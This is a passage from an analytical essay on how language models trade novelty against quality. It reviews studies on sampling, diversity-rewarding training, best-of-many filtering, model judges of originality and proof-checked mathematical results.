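The models had the same basic design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and about 1, 10 or 100 million parameters. Larger models did better on the overall score, which multiplies novelty by usefulness, but at every size novelty tended to fall as requirements increased. Schapiro and colleagues call this trade-off a fundamental characteristic of today's language models. They suggest it may explain why models' research ideas seem novel but work less well in practice, since a requirement could stand for a realistic budget or a proper comparison with earlier methods.

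The decline may come partly from the task. Each added requirement can only rule out paths, so even a perfect solver may have to settle for a less novel one. The study scaled novelty against simple one-link paths. Comparing the models' paths with the most novel valid path instead would show how much of the decline is due to the models.

The study also cannot show that the trade-off persists in current models, as Schapiro and colleagues partly acknowledge. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4,000 times as many parameters as their largest model. *CreativeBench* (2026), which tested much larger models, found that scale helped them combine known elements more than it helped them move away from routine solutions.

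Results can improve even if the trade-off persists. If a larger model finds more novel paths than a smaller one whatever the number of requirements, novelty may still fall as requirements increase, but users get a better combination of novelty and usefulness.

### Moving along a trade-off or shifting it

A method moves along a trade-off when it increases novelty and lowers quality, or the reverse. It shifts the trade-off when it increases one without lowering the other. Suppose, with invented ratings out of ten, that a model's stories score 3 for novelty and 8 for quality at a low temperature, 5 and 6 at a medium one, and 7 and 3 at a high one. If a new prompt produces stories that score 5 and 7, it has shifted the trade-off, because its stories are as novel as those at the medium temperature and higher in quality. Compared only with the low temperature, the prompt would look like a move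 along the trade-off, because novelty rises from 3 to 5 and quality falls from 8 to 7.

To tell the two apart, an experiment must measure novelty and quality on the same answers and test each method at several settings. Measuring novelty alone is not enough because, as *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out, random output can do very well on the test of ten unrelated words. The quality measure also should not favour typical text. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) treats low perplexity as high quality in one test, which favours probable text by definition.

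In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using models with public training data. The models completed stories, wrote lines of poetry and solved practical problems with household objects. Originality was the share of an answer's short word sequences that did not occur in the training data, and GPT-4o rated quality. The table shows both on a scale from 0 to 1, with originality based on five-word sequences.

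| Task and measure | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B | OLMo 7B after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, originality | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Stories, quality | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.852 |
| Poetry, originality | 0.324 | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Poetry, quality | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.617 |
| Practical problems, originality | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.559 |
| Practical problems, quality | 0.278 | 0.458 | 0.620 |

Instruction tuning and preference training raised both originality and quality in all three tasks, so they improved the trade-off. The larger base model also did better overall, mainly because its stories and solutions were better. But raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 made answers more original and lower in quality. Asking for novelty in the prompt had a similar but smaller effect.

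The result for later training comes from a single pair of models. Originality here means new wording, so a river metaphor in new words would count as original. The result also describes single answers, so it is compatible with the evidence that later training makes the answers within a set more alike.

Verbalized Sampling seems mostly to trade quality for novelty. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared it with other methods on three models and four datasets. Verbalized Sampling gave the most novel answers in every case, as measured by embedding distance, but usually also the lowest-quality ones. Zhang and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of quality, perhaps because they tested mostly larger models.

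The evidence that editing a model's weights shifts the trade-off is inconclusive. Schapiro and colleagues took the combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness ratings that at least one answer matched or exceeded on all three, and calculated the volume these combinations fill when each rating is an axis. The volume was 15.2% larger for the edited models, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.18).

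Training for quality and variety together looks more promising. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced DARLING, a method that rewards good answers more when they differ in meaning from the model's other answers. It produced better and more varied answers than ordinary reinforcement learning at two model sizes and across a range of temperatures.

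Albalak and colleagues compared DARLING with their own method, which trains only the hint-writing model. They collected 64 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 100 requests and used a classifier to group answers that were essentially the same. For the last column, they first removed answers that scored too low for quality or were too close to one of the model's ordinary answers.

| Method | Quality, out of 100 | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that are good and unusual |
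|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Hints from an untrained model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Training on quality, embedding diversity and distance | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING, with distance added to the reward | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Hints from a trained model | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The trained hints gave the most answers that were both good and unusual, although average quality was almost five points lower than with the plain request. On all three measures, they did better than training the answering model for embedding diversity. The original DARLING, without the added reward for distance, raised quality to 93.6 but had no clear effect on variety (20.5 distinct answers), so this test only partly reproduced its earlier success.

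Stronger evidence of a shift comes from four commercial models that played no part in the training. With the hints, they gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and quality rose by 0.5% to 4.6%. However, the quality score included surprise, so part of the gain in novelty may have counted as quality. Each answer also had its own hint, whereas the plain request was the same every time. A comparison with 64 different personas would show whether the training adds much beyond varying the prompt.

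### Generating many answers and filtering them

A user who can choose among many drafts needs only one good, unusual answer, even if such answers are rare. Suppose 2% of drafts are both unusual and good. The chance that 100 independent drafts contain at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The model's average answer has not improved, but the user has an 87% chance of having something better to choose from.

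Repetition can remove most of this benefit. Suppose a model has only one idea per request, and for 2% of requests that idea is unusual and good. All 100 drafts then share the same idea, so the chance of success stays at 2%. Real models fall between this case and fully independent drafts. The 64 plain answers from Qwen3-8B contained about 18 distinct ones on average. If each distinct answer counts as one attempt with a 2% chance of success, the overall chance is about 30%, compared with 73% for 64 independent drafts. With the 45 distinct answers that the trained hints produced, it would be about 60%. These estimates are rough, because rare answers are probably more likely than common ones to be unusual and less likely to be good.

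Someone also has to recognise the good draft. If a judge keeps 80% of the drafts that are both unusual and good, the chance that at least one of them survives from 100 independent drafts is about 80%. If the judge prefers familiar answers and keeps only 20% of the unusual, good drafts, the chance falls to 33%. Generating more drafts would help, but it would also give the judge more familiar ones to choose instead.

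### Models as judges of originality

A person can read 100 short ideas but probably not 100 stories, so developers often use a model as the judge. Models judge short technical ideas fairly well. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, had people and models rate students' solutions to design problems, such as how to help people with learning impairments remember information. An expert panel had already scored the solutions for originality. The ratings of 72 people with science or engineering degrees correlated with the panel's scores at 0.44 to 0.47. The correlations for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were 0.60 and 0.67, and giving the models three scored examples beforehand raised them to 0.74 and 0.76.

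Unlike people, the models gave most solutions a 2 out of 5 and hardly ever gave a 5, so a filter that kept only solutions rated 5 would discard nearly all of them. Choosing the highest-ranked solutions instead would avoid this problem.

It is less clear whether the models can tell a clever idea from one that is merely strange. Laverghetta and colleagues also asked for separate ratings of how clever, uncommon and remote from everyday ideas each solution was. People's ratings of these qualities correlated moderately with their ratings of originality. After the models had seen the examples, some of their correlations reached 0.99, which suggests that they barely distinguished some of these qualities from originality. A filter based on such scores might keep uncommon solutions that have little other merit.

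Model judges seem to do worse with stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they preferred models' own writing and that their scores did not match people's on the most subjective qualities. Such a judge could discard unusual stories because they do not read like a model's typical work. Automatic measures based on tokens were no better, and their correlations with people's ratings were near zero for all 11 qualities.

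### When a program can check the answer

Mathematics avoids the problem of taste, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof however unfamiliar it looks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step. They show that, over ordinary numbers, no fixed power of the problem's size limits the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent, although one does for the closely related determinant.

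A correct proof that solves a problem open for more than four decades is both novel and fully effective. The proofs contradict the conclusion that models cannot reach expert standards. They do not directly contradict Cropley's calculation, because it covers only simple ways of generating text.

The proofs may be weaker evidence of other kinds of originality. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that success through search and recombination does not show that a model can invent a new basic concept. This argument is a reason not to generalise from proofs to every creative task, but it does not make the proofs less novel.

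A checker also doesn't help if the search never reaches a valid answer. *ALPS* (2026) tests whether models can construct infinite mathematical structures that obey newly generated laws, or prove that none exist. The strongest language model in the study solved 14% of the easier problems and constructed nothing for the hard ones. Giving conventional proving programs twenty times as long produced just 23 more proofs that a law allows only trivial structures, and no new structures.

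For most open-ended requests, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is a practical trial, which takes far longer than producing a draft. In Si and colleagues' follow-up study, the work took 103 hours per project. At that rate, testing 100 research ideas would take more than 10,000 hours, so a fallible judge would still have to decide which ones to try.
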